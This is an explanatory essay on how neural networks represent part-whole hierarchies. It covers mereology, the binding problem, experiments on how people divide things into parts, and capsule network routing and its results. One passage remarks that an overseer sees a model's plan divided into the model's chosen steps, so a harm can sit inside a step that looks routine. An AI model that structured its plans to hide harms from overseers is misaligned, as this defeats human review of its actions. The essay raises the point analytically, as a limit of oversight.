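# How neural networks learn parts and wholes, and whether overseers can rely on it

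## What is a part-whole hierarchy, and why is it hard for a neural network to hold one?

A part-whole hierarchy is a tree in which each thing divides into parts, and those parts into further parts. In a photograph of a woman looking into the camera, for example, the person is at the top of the tree, her face is below that, her eyes, nose and mouth are below the face, and her nostrils are below the nose. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, cites strong psychological evidence that people parse scenes in this way. He concludes that anyone who wants a network to understand images as people do must work out how it could represent such trees.

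### The part-of relation

Mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, uses the word "part" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), revised in June 2026, counts the handle of a mug, the left half of a cake and the first act of a play as parts alike. Most theories in the field accept three principles. With x ≤ y for "x is part of y", they are:

- Reflexivity: everything is part of itself (x ≤ x).
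- Transitivity: any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing (if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z).
- Antisymmetry: no two things are part of each other (if x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y).

Reflexivity means that everything is part of itself, which is mostly a convention and sounds odd when applied to a nose. Philosophers treat identity as the limiting case of parthood and use "proper part" for a part that is not the whole thing. Transitivity is more substantive. If the nostril is part of the nose and the nose is part of the face, then the nostril is part of the face, though ordinary speech sometimes seems to break this rule. Antisymmetry means that two different things can't be parts of each other, so the face is not part of the nose. Together with transitivity, it also rules out longer loops, so proper parts always lie below their wholes.

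These principles are not enough to produce a tree. The left half of the woman's face is a part of it, and so is her nose, but the two overlap and neither contains the other. Mereology allows both as parts, but a tree cannot include both because the left nostril would then belong to two branches. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a page of text, which can be divided into lines or into sentences but not into both at once. Drawing a part-whole tree therefore requires choosing among the possible parts.

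### Parts and kinds

A hierarchy of kinds is also layered, and it is easy to confuse with a hierarchy of parts. A nose, for example, is part of a face and also a kind of sense organ. "Is a kind of" obeys the same three principles as "is part of", so those principles can't distinguish the two. The difference is that a kind inherits properties from the broader kind above it. In Hinton's example, an elephant is a mammal, so it suckles its young, and nobody needs to record that fact separately for elephants. A part doesn't inherit the properties of its whole in this way, so the woman's nose has no eyes even though her face has two.

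The same feature can belong to both a part-whole hierarchy and a hierarchy of kinds. A hooked beak is part of a bird, and it also distinguishes a type of bird. Kinds need not form a strict tree, since a dog inherits some properties from canines and others from pets. A network might have learned a great deal about noses as a kind, including their likeness to snouts and beaks, and still not represent which face in a photograph a given nose belongs to.

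### What a network has to work with

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights, usually using a very large number of examples. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast this approach with an older one in which people designed both the symbols and the rules of inference by hand. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the activity of the neurons changes from one picture to the next.

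An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses to represent something, such as a word, an object or a piece of an image. A vision transformer, now a common type of image network, cuts a picture into small squares called patches and gives each one an embedding, which it revises layer by layer. In a photograph of a face, one patch might cover a nostril, its neighbours the rest of the nose, and others the cheek or the wall behind.

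The revision relies on attention, the operation by which each patch draws information from the others according to their relevance. In the simple version that Hinton adopts, relevance is the scalar product of two embeddings: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The weight that patch x gives to patch y is

w(x, y) = exp(β x·y) / Σ exp(β x·z),

where the sum runs over all the patches z to which x attends, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose that a patch on the nose has scalar products of 2, 1 and 0 with a second nose patch, a cheek patch and a wall patch. With β = 1 the three weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3 the second nose patch alone receives 0.95.

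As a refinement, standard transformers derive three vectors from each patch's embedding: a query, a key and a value. The more closely one patch's query matches another's key, the more of the second patch's value passes to the first. This lets a patch on the mouth draw on a patch on the nose even though the two look nothing alike.

To find out what information such embeddings hold, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity without changing the network. If the probe can predict from the embeddings alone whether the photograph contains a nose, the embeddings hold that information, though the network may not use it. A probe that is too simple may also miss information that is present.

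### One network, many trees

If a second person leans into the photograph in profile, with one eye hidden, the new tree has two people, two faces and three visible eyes. A conventional computer program handles this easily because it sets aside memory for each node and stores pointers from each node to its neighbours. It builds a different tree for the next picture.

A neural network has no obvious equivalent of that step, which is the problem Hinton raises. Every image has its own parse tree (the tree of parts that correctly describes it), but the network is the same for all images. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights determine what it does, and they cannot change completely between one image and the next. So the network cannot assign a new group of neurons to represent the second face.

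One answer is to reserve neurons in advance for every type of part that might appear in every region of the image. Hinton, who had worked on such systems, calls this "rather cumbersome". His later proposal, GLOM, instead gives the same vector to all the locations that belong to one node. A fixed network may still be able to represent changing trees, since its neurons can take on an enormous number of patterns of activity. But the tree for a particular photograph has to be in that activity, so someone who inspects only the wiring will not find it.

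### The binding problem

Representing objects through activity raises the binding problem, which is how to represent which features belong to the same object. It arises even in pictures much simpler than faces. Suppose a network has one neuron each for red, blue, square and circle. A red square beside a blue circle activates all four, and so does a blue square beside a red circle. Similarly, in the photograph of two people, a list of "blue eyes, brown eyes, grey hair, black hair" doesn't show who has which. Greff and colleagues trace the first statement of a simple form of the problem in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

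Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turned this into a measurable quantity. They describe a scene by two codes. The feature code F records which features are present anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records which combinations are present. O determines F, but F does not determine O. With two colours and two shapes, seven different sets of objects share the feature code "red, blue, square, circle". If Z is the network's activity, its binding information is

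I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about which objects are present and subtracts what remains once Z is known. Subtracting the information that Z carries about F as well leaves only what it holds about the pairings.

They applied the measure to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, using images that each contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from eight colours and eight shapes. There were 39.9 bits of uncertainty to resolve. Their best probe recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5%, from the summary token, a single vector that stands for the whole image. A linear probe recovered only 14.3% from the same vector, so the choice of probe matters a lot. A probe with attention recovered 92.2% from the full set of patch embeddings. When the object it was probing for was present, its attention almost always peaked on one of that object's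 patches. Much of the binding here seems to come from location, since the patch that lies on the red square can carry both "red" and "square".

The shapes in that test did not overlap. In rendered scenes of solid objects, the average of the patch embeddings was joined to the summary token. The share of binding information beyond the features fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera was lowered and the objects hid more of one another.

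*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) also gives evidence that networks use location in this way. It studied Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. The model's middle layers work out the position of the object it is about to describe, and later layers retrieve the colour and shape found there. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects in those later layers, the model gave the other object's colour, with an efficacy of 93 to 99% depending on the pair of positions. They traced the model's binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

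Such errors arise because a network saves resources by reusing the same features across objects. Keeping a separate representation for every combination would avoid the confusion, but the network would need a great many of them and would lose what red squares and red circles have in common. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that the embeddings of a later Qwen model fit a code of shared features better (a correlation of 0.93) than a code of separate combinations (0.63). When the model had to find a target such as a green T, its misdirected attention went mainly to objects that shared the target's colour or letter. Training models to give the coordinates of objects one at a time eliminated the binding errors on the tasks they tested.

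Location is less useful when the things to bind are parts. The patch on the woman's nostril is on a nostril, a nose, a face and a person at once. If the two people in the photograph press their cheeks together, a network can't tell from nearness alone which eye belongs to whom.

### Layers of features are not yet parts

At first sight, ordinary image networks already seem to hold a part-whole hierarchy. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented images of what the neurons of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, respond to. Early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The article's appendix shows dog eyes in one of the middle layers. Eye detectors seem to feed face detectors, just as eyes make up part of a face.

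Greff and colleagues distinguish a part-whole hierarchy from the feature hierarchy that a network's layers form, in which complex detectors draw on simpler ones. The parts in a part-whole hierarchy are themselves objects, connected by a general relation, "is part of", and the network has to separate them anew for each image. In a feature hierarchy, the link between an eye detector and a face detector is a weight, which is the same for every picture, including pictures without a face. When the picture shows the two people cheek to cheek, a face detector draws on any eye activity within its field of view, including activity from a neighbour's eye, and the feature hierarchy need not record which eye belongs to which face.

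A detector that responds to faces doesn't necessarily respond to their structure. Greff and colleagues cite findings that many apparent object detectors are better understood as detectors of textures that occur with the object. Classifiers of that period relied more on texture than on shape, and scrambling an image while preserving its local detail impaired their recognition less than people's. A face detector of this sort might respond to skin, lashes and lips in almost any arrangement.

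That evidence comes from 2020 and earlier, mostly from convolutional networks, the type that preceded vision transformers. Greff and colleagues also doubted that larger networks and more data would be enough to learn representations of objects from raw images. The DINOv2 results on binding colour to shape are evidence against that doubt. But their distinction still holds, because a network can pair every colour with its shape without assigning a nostril to a nose.

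They add that the most useful division depends on the task. Someone moving a stack of chairs can treat it as one object, but someone counting them needs each chair, and someone repairing a chair needs its parts. Plans also divide into steps and steps within steps, and a model's account of its plan uses one of the possible divisions. An overseer (the person who judges the plan, or a system acting for that person) sees the plan divided that way, so a harm the overseer would have listed separately may be part of a step that looks routine.

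## How do people divide things into parts?

People name only a small fraction of the parts that mereology allows. Someone listing the parts of a face, for example, is likely to mention the eyes, nose and mouth but not the left half. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have all tried to explain why people name some parts and not others.

### When do things compose a further thing?

The three principles of parthood describe how parts relate to wholes, but they don't determine which wholes exist. Classical mereology, which grew out of the work of Stanisław Leśniewski and of Henry Leonard and Nelson Goodman in the first half of the twentieth century, adds universalism, the much stronger principle that any things compose a whole, however different or far apart they are. Things compose a whole if each of them is part of it and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. Two things overlap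 if they have a part in common.

In *The Moon and Sixpence*, Van Cleve (2008) describes an object made up of the moon and six pennies on his desk. If the moon and the pennies had no parts of their own, universalism would yield 2⁷ − 1 = 127 objects, one for each way of choosing one or more of the seven. Universalism therefore doesn't help us choose a tree.

In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen asked when some things compose a further thing. Universalists answer "always" and nihilists answer "never". Other possible answers are that things compose something when they touch, or when they are fastened together. Van Inwagen himself answered that they do so only when their activities constitute a life, so on his view there are apple trees but no apples.

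Philosophers often test these answers against common sense, but they disagree about what counts as common sense. Rose and Schaffer (2017) document the dispute in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*. Eli Hirsch called it "crazy" to say in plain English that something consists of his nose and the Eiffel Tower. David Lewis thought people merely ignore such objects, much as someone who says all the beer is in the fridge ignores the beer in the shops. Amie Thomasson predicted that ordinary people would accept such an object if someone explained the term for it.

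### Six kinds of part

The English word "part" covers several relations. A bicycle has wheels and is partly aluminium, but "wheels" answers the question "What are its parts?" and "aluminium" answers "What is it made of?" *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* (Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, 1987) uses contrasts like this to distinguish six kinds of part. The kinds differ in whether a part's position serves a function, whether the parts resemble the whole, and whether a part can be separated from the whole.

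| Kind of part | Example | Position serves a function | Resembles the whole | Can come away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle of a cup | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree in a forest | no | no | yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice of a pie | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel in a bicycle | no | no | no |
| Feature of an activity | paying, in shopping | yes | no | no |
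| Place in an area | oasis in a desert | no | yes | no |

A handle works only in a few positions, whereas a tree can stand almost anywhere in its forest. Parts also differ in whether they are the same kind of thing as the whole, as a slice of pie is and a tree in a forest is not.

Some cases are hard to classify. Cutting up a typewriter with a hacksaw produces pieces of a typewriter, but a mechanic wouldn't call most of them parts. Winston and colleagues group pieces with portions because both have arbitrary boundaries, although a piece of a typewriter, unlike a slice of pie, is not the same kind of thing as the whole. Activities raise a different problem, since frying seems to be both a part of cooking and a type of cooking.

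The classification rests mainly on the judgement of its three authors, but experiments give it some support. In an earlier study that they cite, undergraduates sorted word pairs representing 31 relations, including five kinds of part, and their groups matched those of linguists fairly well. Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston (1988), in *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations*, asked people to sort only examples of part-whole relations. Three major types emerged, illustrated by these pairs: a cup and its handle, a cup and its china, and growing up and adolescence. People with no training in the subject do seem to separate kinds of part, though their main divisions are broader than the classification's six.

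### Why a part of a part may not sound like a part

A branch is part of a tree and the tree is part of a forest, but it sounds wrong to call the branch part of the forest. Proietti and Lenci (2025) use this example in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* to illustrate Winston and colleagues' explanation that "part" changes meaning between the two premises. The branch is a component of the tree, but the tree is a member of the forest. With these narrower words, the inference no longer looks tempting, since the branch is neither a component nor a member of the forest.

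If A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is part of C, as long as both are the same kind of part. In Winston and colleagues' example, Simpson's finger is part of his hand and his hand is part of his body, so his finger is part of his body. But Simpson is a different kind of part of the Philosophy Department, and his finger is not part of it. Winston and colleagues give a counterexample for each of the 15 pairs of different kinds. For instance, a handle is part of a spoon and a spoon is part of eating soup, but a handle is not part of eating soup.

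Some of their examples are less convincing. They reject "This tree is part of Germany", said of a tree in the Black Forest, though many speakers would probably accept it. They mark "The refrigerator is part of the house" with a question mark in the main text, but in the appendix they give almost the same sentence an asterisk, their sign for a clearer failure. They also concede that nothing sounds wrong with calling the head of a statue part of the museum collection to which the statue belongs. They answer that this may be true but doesn't follow from the premises, because the head would have to count as an item in its own right.

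Mixing kinds can't explain every failure. A house has a door and the door has a handle, but saying that the house has a handle sounds odd, even though both the door and the handle seem to be components. The linguist D. A. Cruse suggested that the handle's function extends only to the door. Winston and colleagues object that a Venturi valve functions only within a carburettor and is still part of the car. They prefer another of Cruse's suggestions, that people think of the door as attached to the house. Attachment isn't transitive, since fingers are attached to hands and hands to arms, but fingers are not attached to arms.

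The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends transitivity by separating a broad sense of "part" from narrower ones. A functional part of a functional part need not be a functional part of the whole, but it is still a part in the broad sense. On this view, the branch is part of the forest. So neither accepting nor rejecting the sentence is by itself evidence that a language model is confused about parts, since it may accept the sentence because it is following mereology or reject it because it is following ordinary English.

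### Where people cut a shape

People can divide a shape that they have never seen and cannot name, so language isn't their only guide to parts. In *Parts of Recognition* (1984), Donald Hoffman and Whitman Richards proposed a geometrical rule for doing this. When two solid objects push into each other, their surfaces almost always meet in a concave crease. The visual system could therefore find likely parts by cutting a shape where it curves inwards most sharply. On a face in profile, the cuts fall at the bridge of the nose and just beneath the nose, so the rule identifies the nose as a part without requiring any knowledge of noses.

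The rule also explains why the same line divides into different parts when a viewer switches between seeing a vase and seeing two faces in profile in the well-known figure. A stretch of outline that is concave for the faces is convex for the vase, so the cuts move. But geometry can't account for every part that people name. A cheek, for example, has no sharp crease around it.

In *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (1984), Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway asked people to list the attributes of things at several levels of generality, such as furniture, table and card table. People listed many parts at the middle level, which psychologists call the basic level, and few at the most general one. Basic-level categories such as tables and chairs differ in their parts, while types of table mostly share their parts and differ in other ways. People also tended to agree about which parts were good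 examples of parts. A part seemed to be a better example the more noticeable it was and the more it mattered to the object's function.

Hinton demonstrates that people also impose a frame of reference on a shape. He asks them to imagine a wire cube resting on a table and then tip it, keeping the front bottom right corner in place, until the top back left corner is directly above that corner. When asked to point to the other corners, people commonly point to four in a level square. A cube has eight corners, so there are six others, three of them a third of the way up and three two-thirds of the way up. People who know what a cube is can miss two of its corners when its edges no longer line up with the vertical and horizontal.

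His second demonstration uses six rods in a fixed arrangement that people can see as either a crown or a zig-zag. Every rod has the same position and depth in both views. Two of the rods are obviously parallel in the zig-zag, but no parallel pair stands out in the crown. One person can therefore divide the same object correctly in two ways and notice different facts about it each time.

### Does a whole need a purpose?

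Rose and Schaffer tested what ordinary people believe about composition, using participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one story, two political rivals seal an agreement with a handshake. One onlooker, Liz, says that they have created a new, larger thing made up of both of them, and another, Andy, denies it. Participants chose a number from 1 (Andy is right) to 7 (Liz is right). A second group read the same story, but with the pair also serving as a model for a sculptor. The average answer was 2.48 in the first group and 4.86 in the second.

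They found the same pattern in three other sets of stories. In each, a higher number means more agreement that the things composed something.

| Things in the story | Purpose | Average without purpose | Average with purpose | Answers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people shaking hands | model for a sculpture | 2.48 | 4.86 | 55 |
| Two "gollywags", an invented kind of object | back support | 3.85 | 5.15 | 115 |
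| Two animals glued together | detecting explosives | 3.00 | 4.70 | 204 |
| Rocks from an avalanche | making a lawn beautiful | 3.05 | 5.05 or 5.84 | 169 |

Gluing the gollywags together made no detectable difference compared with putting them in contact, which is a problem for the view that common sense requires things to be fastened together to form a whole. The rocks averaged 5.05 when the homeowner decided they looked beautiful where they had fallen, and 5.84 when he arranged them himself.

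In a fifth experiment, a man ties two ropes together to drag an old water heater out of his yard. When the heater moved, 63% of participants said he had made a single, unified object, compared with 36% when it didn't.

Rose and Schaffer also tested Lewis's suggestion that people accept scattered objects but leave them out of conversation. In a new version of the handshake story, Andy said that the two politicians had always composed a larger object, even if nobody usually talked about it, and Liz denied that any such object existed. Rose and Schaffer report that the 29 participants analysed agreed strongly with Liz, with an average rating of 1.88. But they also write that they used the same scale as before, on which 1 meant that Andy was right. Unless they reversed the scale without mentioning it, the result supports Lewis.

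Korman and Carmichael (2017), in *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, dispute the conclusion that purpose drives these judgements. They point out that in the stories with a purpose, somebody also intends to make a particular kind of thing, such as a back support or a bomb detector. But people can intend to make something that has no purpose. A child might stack her stuffed animals to make an "animal pyramid" and insist that it isn't for anything. If people would still call the pyramid one object, their judgements may depend on intention rather than purpose.

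The rope experiment is evidence against this explanation, because the man ties the ropes with the same intention in both stories and only his success differs. But the effect was small, and the experiment had only 68 usable answers. An intention to make something also doesn't easily explain the case of the rocks that stayed where they fell.

Korman and Carmichael's objections to the wording are harder to dismiss. The story about the sculptor calls the two politicians "a model", which may suggest to participants that the politicians form one thing. Participants may also picture different scenes depending on whether the story includes a purpose. When the mice are glued together for no purpose, a reader might imagine them stuck at odd angles and struggling, but mice that find explosives quickly presumably run side by side. The avalanche stories have a further weakness. In the versions with a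 purpose, but not in the others, the homeowner himself concludes that the rocks compose a new object, so participants may have been agreeing with him.

Rose (2021), in *Mentalizing Objects*, replies that purpose affects judgements even when no agent is present. In one study he cites, sulphur dioxide displaces much of the water in a cloud forest. People were more likely to say that the cloud forest survived if it continued to sustain the local ecosystem. This is evidence about when an existing thing persists, not directly about when several things compose one. Rose attributes the effect of purpose to people's tendency to see intention and design throughout nature. He accepts that creative intentions could matter on this view, as long as no actual agent has to have them, which brings the two sides closer together.

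Rose and Schaffer conclude that metaphysicians should ignore folk judgements of composition because those judgements depend on a mistaken view of nature. Korman and Carmichael answer that artefacts, at least, do have functions. Someone can check whether a model divides things as people do without settling this dispute, because people's judgements are the standard for that comparison even if they are wrong about what exists.

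### How far do people agree?

Tversky and Hemenway found that people agree a good deal about the parts of familiar objects. There is much less agreement about whether a group of things forms a whole at all. Korman and Carmichael note that more than half of the participants chose 3, 4 or 5 on the seven-point scale for the handshake story with the sculptor, and nearly 40% did for the avalanche without a purpose. They take these middling answers as a sign that participants were unsure what to make of the question. If so, an average near 5 doesn't mean that people agree the handshake is an object.

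Participants in the rope experiment had only two options, so it is simple to estimate how often they would agree. When the heater moved, 63% chose one object and 37% chose two. The chance that two participants picked at random would give the same answer is therefore 0.63² + 0.37², or about 53%. The chance is about 54% for the case where the heater stayed put, and it would be 50% if participants answered by tossing a coin. Rose also describes a version of the ship of Theseus in which a sailor replaces every plank of his ship and then builds a second ship from the old planks. Participants split over which ship was the original until they were told that only one of them worked properly.

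Some apparent disagreements arise because "part of" has several meanings. Winston and colleagues observe that "The Capitol is part of Washington" can mean that the building is a place in the city, a component of it or a member of a collection of buildings. Other disagreements are only about how finely to divide a thing. A person who stops at the nose and another who continues to the nostrils may have the same tree of parts in mind. The crown and the zig-zag differ more deeply, because neither is a more detailed version of the other.

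These differences limit what we can measure by comparing a model with people. A model that always gave the majority answer about the ropes would still disagree with more than a third of the participants. On such questions, comparing a model's answers with the spread of human answers makes more sense than marking them right or wrong.

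## How do capsule networks build wholes from parts?

A capsule network has groups of neurons, called capsules, for the parts and objects that might appear in an image. Each capsule's activity represents one part or object and its pose, meaning its position, orientation and size. For each image, a procedure called routing chooses a parent for each part, which is the whole it belongs to. This produces a tree whose nodes are the active capsules and whose branches connect parts to their parents. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) compares the tree to a sculpture carved from a rock, where the rock is the network, which stays the same from image to image.

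This gives a definite account of how a network with fixed wiring could assign a particular nose to a particular face.

### How a part predicts its whole

Noses sit in roughly the same place on every face, so a network can use the pose of a nose to predict the face's position, size and tilt. It can make a separate prediction from an eye. If the two predictions nearly match, the eye and the nose probably belong to the same face. An eye from another person's face would lead the network to predict a face in a different place, even if the two faces were touching.

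Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, express this with matrices. Let Mᵢ be the pose of part i relative to the viewer, and let Wᵢⱼ be a learned matrix that relates part i to whole j. The part's prediction for the pose of the whole, or its vote, is

Vᵢⱼ = Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ.

When the viewer moves, every pose relative to the viewer is multiplied by the same matrix T, so Mᵢ becomes T Mᵢ and the vote becomes T Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ = T Vᵢⱼ. Two votes that agreed before still agree, and both now give the new pose of the face. The network can therefore use the same Wᵢⱼ from any angle. A convolutional network repeats the same small detectors across the image, so it handles shifts well, but it needs extra detectors or training images to handle rotations and changes of size.

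Agreement between votes is stronger evidence when a pose contains more numbers. If two unrelated votes had a one in ten chance of matching on each of six independent numbers, they would have a one in a million chance of matching on all six.

Sabour and colleagues avoid the binding problem by assuming that each location contains at most one thing of each type. If there is only one nose at a location, all the numbers in the nose capsule there must describe that nose. The assumption also means that the network can't represent two noses in the same place.

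### Dynamic routing step by step

In the 2017 design, each capsule outputs a vector. The vector's direction represents the pose and other properties, and its length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that the part or object is present. Let uᵢ be the output of part capsule i. Routing then works as follows.

1. Each part votes for each possible whole: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ.
2. The network divides each part among the possible wholes, using coupling coefficients: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ). The sum runs over all the wholes k, so the couplings of each part add up to 1. The scores bᵢⱼ normally start at 0, which gives every whole an equal share.
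3. Each whole adds up its votes, weighted by the couplings: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ.
4. A squashing function keeps the direction of the sum but brings its length below 1: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) · (sⱼ / |sⱼ|). Short vectors shrink almost to nothing, and long ones end up just under 1.
5. The network raises the score of each part and whole that agree: bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, usually for three rounds in all. The formula in step 2 is the softmax, which attention also uses. Here it divides each part's weight among the wholes, much as slot attention, a later method, divides each input's weight among the slots. In ordinary attention, the softmax instead divides each receiver's weight among the sources of information.

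Suppose parts A and B could each belong to a face or a boat. Their votes for the face are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), which nearly agree. Their votes for the boat are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites.

In the first round all the couplings are 0.5. The sum for the face is (0.95, 0.05), which has a squared length of 0.905. Squashing gives it a length of 0.905 / 1.905, or about 0.475, so the face vector is about (0.474, 0.025). The votes for the boat cancel to (0, 0). The agreement with the face is 0.474 for A and 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.429 for B, and the agreement with the boat is 0 for both. A's coupling to the face therefore rises to exp(0.474) / (exp(0.474) + 1), or about 0.62, and B's rises to about 0.61.

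In the second round, the sum for the face is 0.616 × (1, 0) + 0.606 × (0.9, 0.1), or about (1.162, 0.061). Squashing shortens it to (0.574, 0.030). The new agreements are 0.574 for A and 0.520 for B, which raise their scores to 1.049 and 0.949. The couplings to the face rise again, to about 0.74 and 0.72. The boat's votes no longer cancel exactly, because B's coupling to the boat is now slightly larger than A's, but their sum is negligible.

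| Round | Coupling of A to the face | Coupling of B to the face | Length of the face vector | Length of the boat vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 | below 0.001 |

Each round further strengthens the match that the previous round strengthened. With only these two votes, the length of the face vector could not exceed 0.78, even if both couplings reached 1. More parts that agree, or longer votes, would bring the length closer to 1.

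### The original results

Sabour and colleagues built a small network, CapsNet, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Convolutional layers feed 1,152 low-level capsules, which vote for ten higher-level capsules, one for each digit. Routing happens only between these two capsule layers, so the tree has two levels. Training adjusts the matrices so that the vector for a digit in the image has a length of at least 0.9 and the vectors for other digits have lengths of at most 0.1. A second network reconstructs the image from the correct digit's vector, which favours vectors that record how the digit was written. One of the vector's 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width.

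CapsNet misclassified 0.25% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network. The differences were larger on two harder tests. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, CapsNet's error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional network and 7.5% for CapsNet with a single round of routing. On affNIST, a set of digits that have been slightly rotated, sheared, resized or shifted, CapsNet reached 79% accuracy and the convolutional network reached 66%. Both had trained on shifted digits but not on the other distortions.

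The results on photographs were weaker. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of seven CapsNets had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tested on it. Sabour and colleagues attribute this partly to capsules' tendency to account for everything in an image, including backgrounds too varied for a network of reasonable size to model.

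### EM routing and stacked capsule autoencoders

Hinton and colleagues changed the design in 2018 to correct three faults. First, using a vector's length as a probability required the squashing function, which left routing without a sensible quantity to minimise. Second, the measure of agreement barely distinguished good matches from very good ones. Third, transforming a pose vector of n numbers required a matrix of n² numbers. Representing the pose as a matrix with n entries reduced the size of the transformation matrix to n numbers.

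The new version gives each capsule a 4 × 4 pose matrix and a separate probability of being present. Routing looks for clusters of similar votes using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method. EM alternates between assigning each part to the clusters that its vote fits best and recalculating the centre and spread of each cluster. A whole becomes active if using it to describe the poses of its parts takes less information than describing each pose separately.

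"Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" tested a capsule network on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys taken from many angles. The network had an error rate of 1.8%, or 1.4% when its predictions were averaged over several crops of each image. The best earlier method had an error rate of 2.56%. The paper also trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on a third of the horizontal viewing angles, and compared them when both had an error rate of 3.7% on those angles. On new angles, the capsule network had an error rate of 13.5% and the convolutional network 20%.

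Others have struggled to reproduce the main result, and Hinton and colleagues' code is not available. The GitHub project *matrix capsules with em routing* compares several open-source versions, and the best had an error rate of 4.6%.

*Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) reversed the direction of prediction. One stage finds parts by reconstructing the image from movable templates, which come to resemble pen strokes when the images are digits. The next stage proposes objects, and each object predicts the poses of its parts. This gives every part a single parent and removes the need for repeated rounds of routing. The network also learns without labels.

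Given points from up to three squares and triangles, the best model assigned 2.8% of the points to the wrong shape, compared with 26% for a similar network without built-in geometry. Its groupings of unlabelled images matched the true classes 98.7% of the time for MNIST digits and 55% for photographed house numbers, but only 25% for CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Kosiorek and colleagues suggest that fixed templates are too simple for real objects and that the model has no good way to handle backgrounds.

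### Do capsules form a parse tree?

High accuracy on digits doesn't show that a network has found the digits' parts. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues tested directly whether capsule networks find parts in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), using 121 architectures with up to eight layers of routing. Their most detailed results come from ten copies of a network with five layers of capsules, trained on digits and tested on affNIST.

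Mitterreiter and colleagues measured how much each capsule's couplings varied between images. They compared each capsule with an ideal one that sends its output to one parent at a time and uses all the parents equally often. By this measure, capsules in the second layer effectively used only 1.7 parents and those in the third only 1.8, so they conclude that the routing in these layers is almost fixed.

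Some of that effect comes from a shortage of working parent capsules. The couplings varied by 30% of the ideal in both the first and third layers, but the first layer had about 15 working parents available and the third had about six. Low variation isn't necessarily a mistake, since a nose capsule should always couple to a face capsule. But different digits share strokes, so the couplings in a correct tree for digits should vary more than this.

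Two other findings are harder to dismiss. All 16 capsules in the lowest layer were active for every image, although a capsule for a loop, for example, should be inactive when the digit is a 1. The lengths of the capsule vectors also changed when a digit was rotated, resized or shifted, even though the same parts were present.

Adding layers lowered accuracy because many capsules stopped working during training. In the fourth layer, 63% were permanently inactive. Training adjusts a capsule's outgoing matrices in proportion to its activity, and the signal that could reactivate the capsule depends on the size of those matrices. Once the activity and the matrices are both close to zero, neither recovers. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 79% with two layers of routing, 69% with four and 43% with six.

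Size is another obstacle. They calculated that the original design would need about 44 billion parameters in its routing layer for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 1.5 million for MNIST. The highest ImageNet accuracy they found reported for a capsule network was 60%, when the leading transformers and convolutional networks were above 90%.

Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, found what looks like the opposite problem in the original two-level CapsNet. They rounded the couplings to a few levels and, across the 10,000 MNIST test images, counted 8,147 distinct patterns linking the low-level capsules to the chosen digit. If these were parse trees, many images of the same digit should have shared one. Removing unneeded weights made the patterns simpler and more stable, and they could fix the trees completely without losing accuracy. Fixed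 trees are easier to read, but the network then no longer chooses parents afresh for each image, as it was meant to.

### Are capsule networks more robust?

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) argue in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* that the 2017 affNIST comparison used an unusually weak convolutional network. That network lacked global average pooling, a common final step that averages each feature over the whole image. They added this step, made the network's detectors as large as CapsNet's, and stopped training each network when it reached about 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits.

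| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from the 2017 comparison | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices and routing | 7.5 million | 89.0% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices, without routing | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

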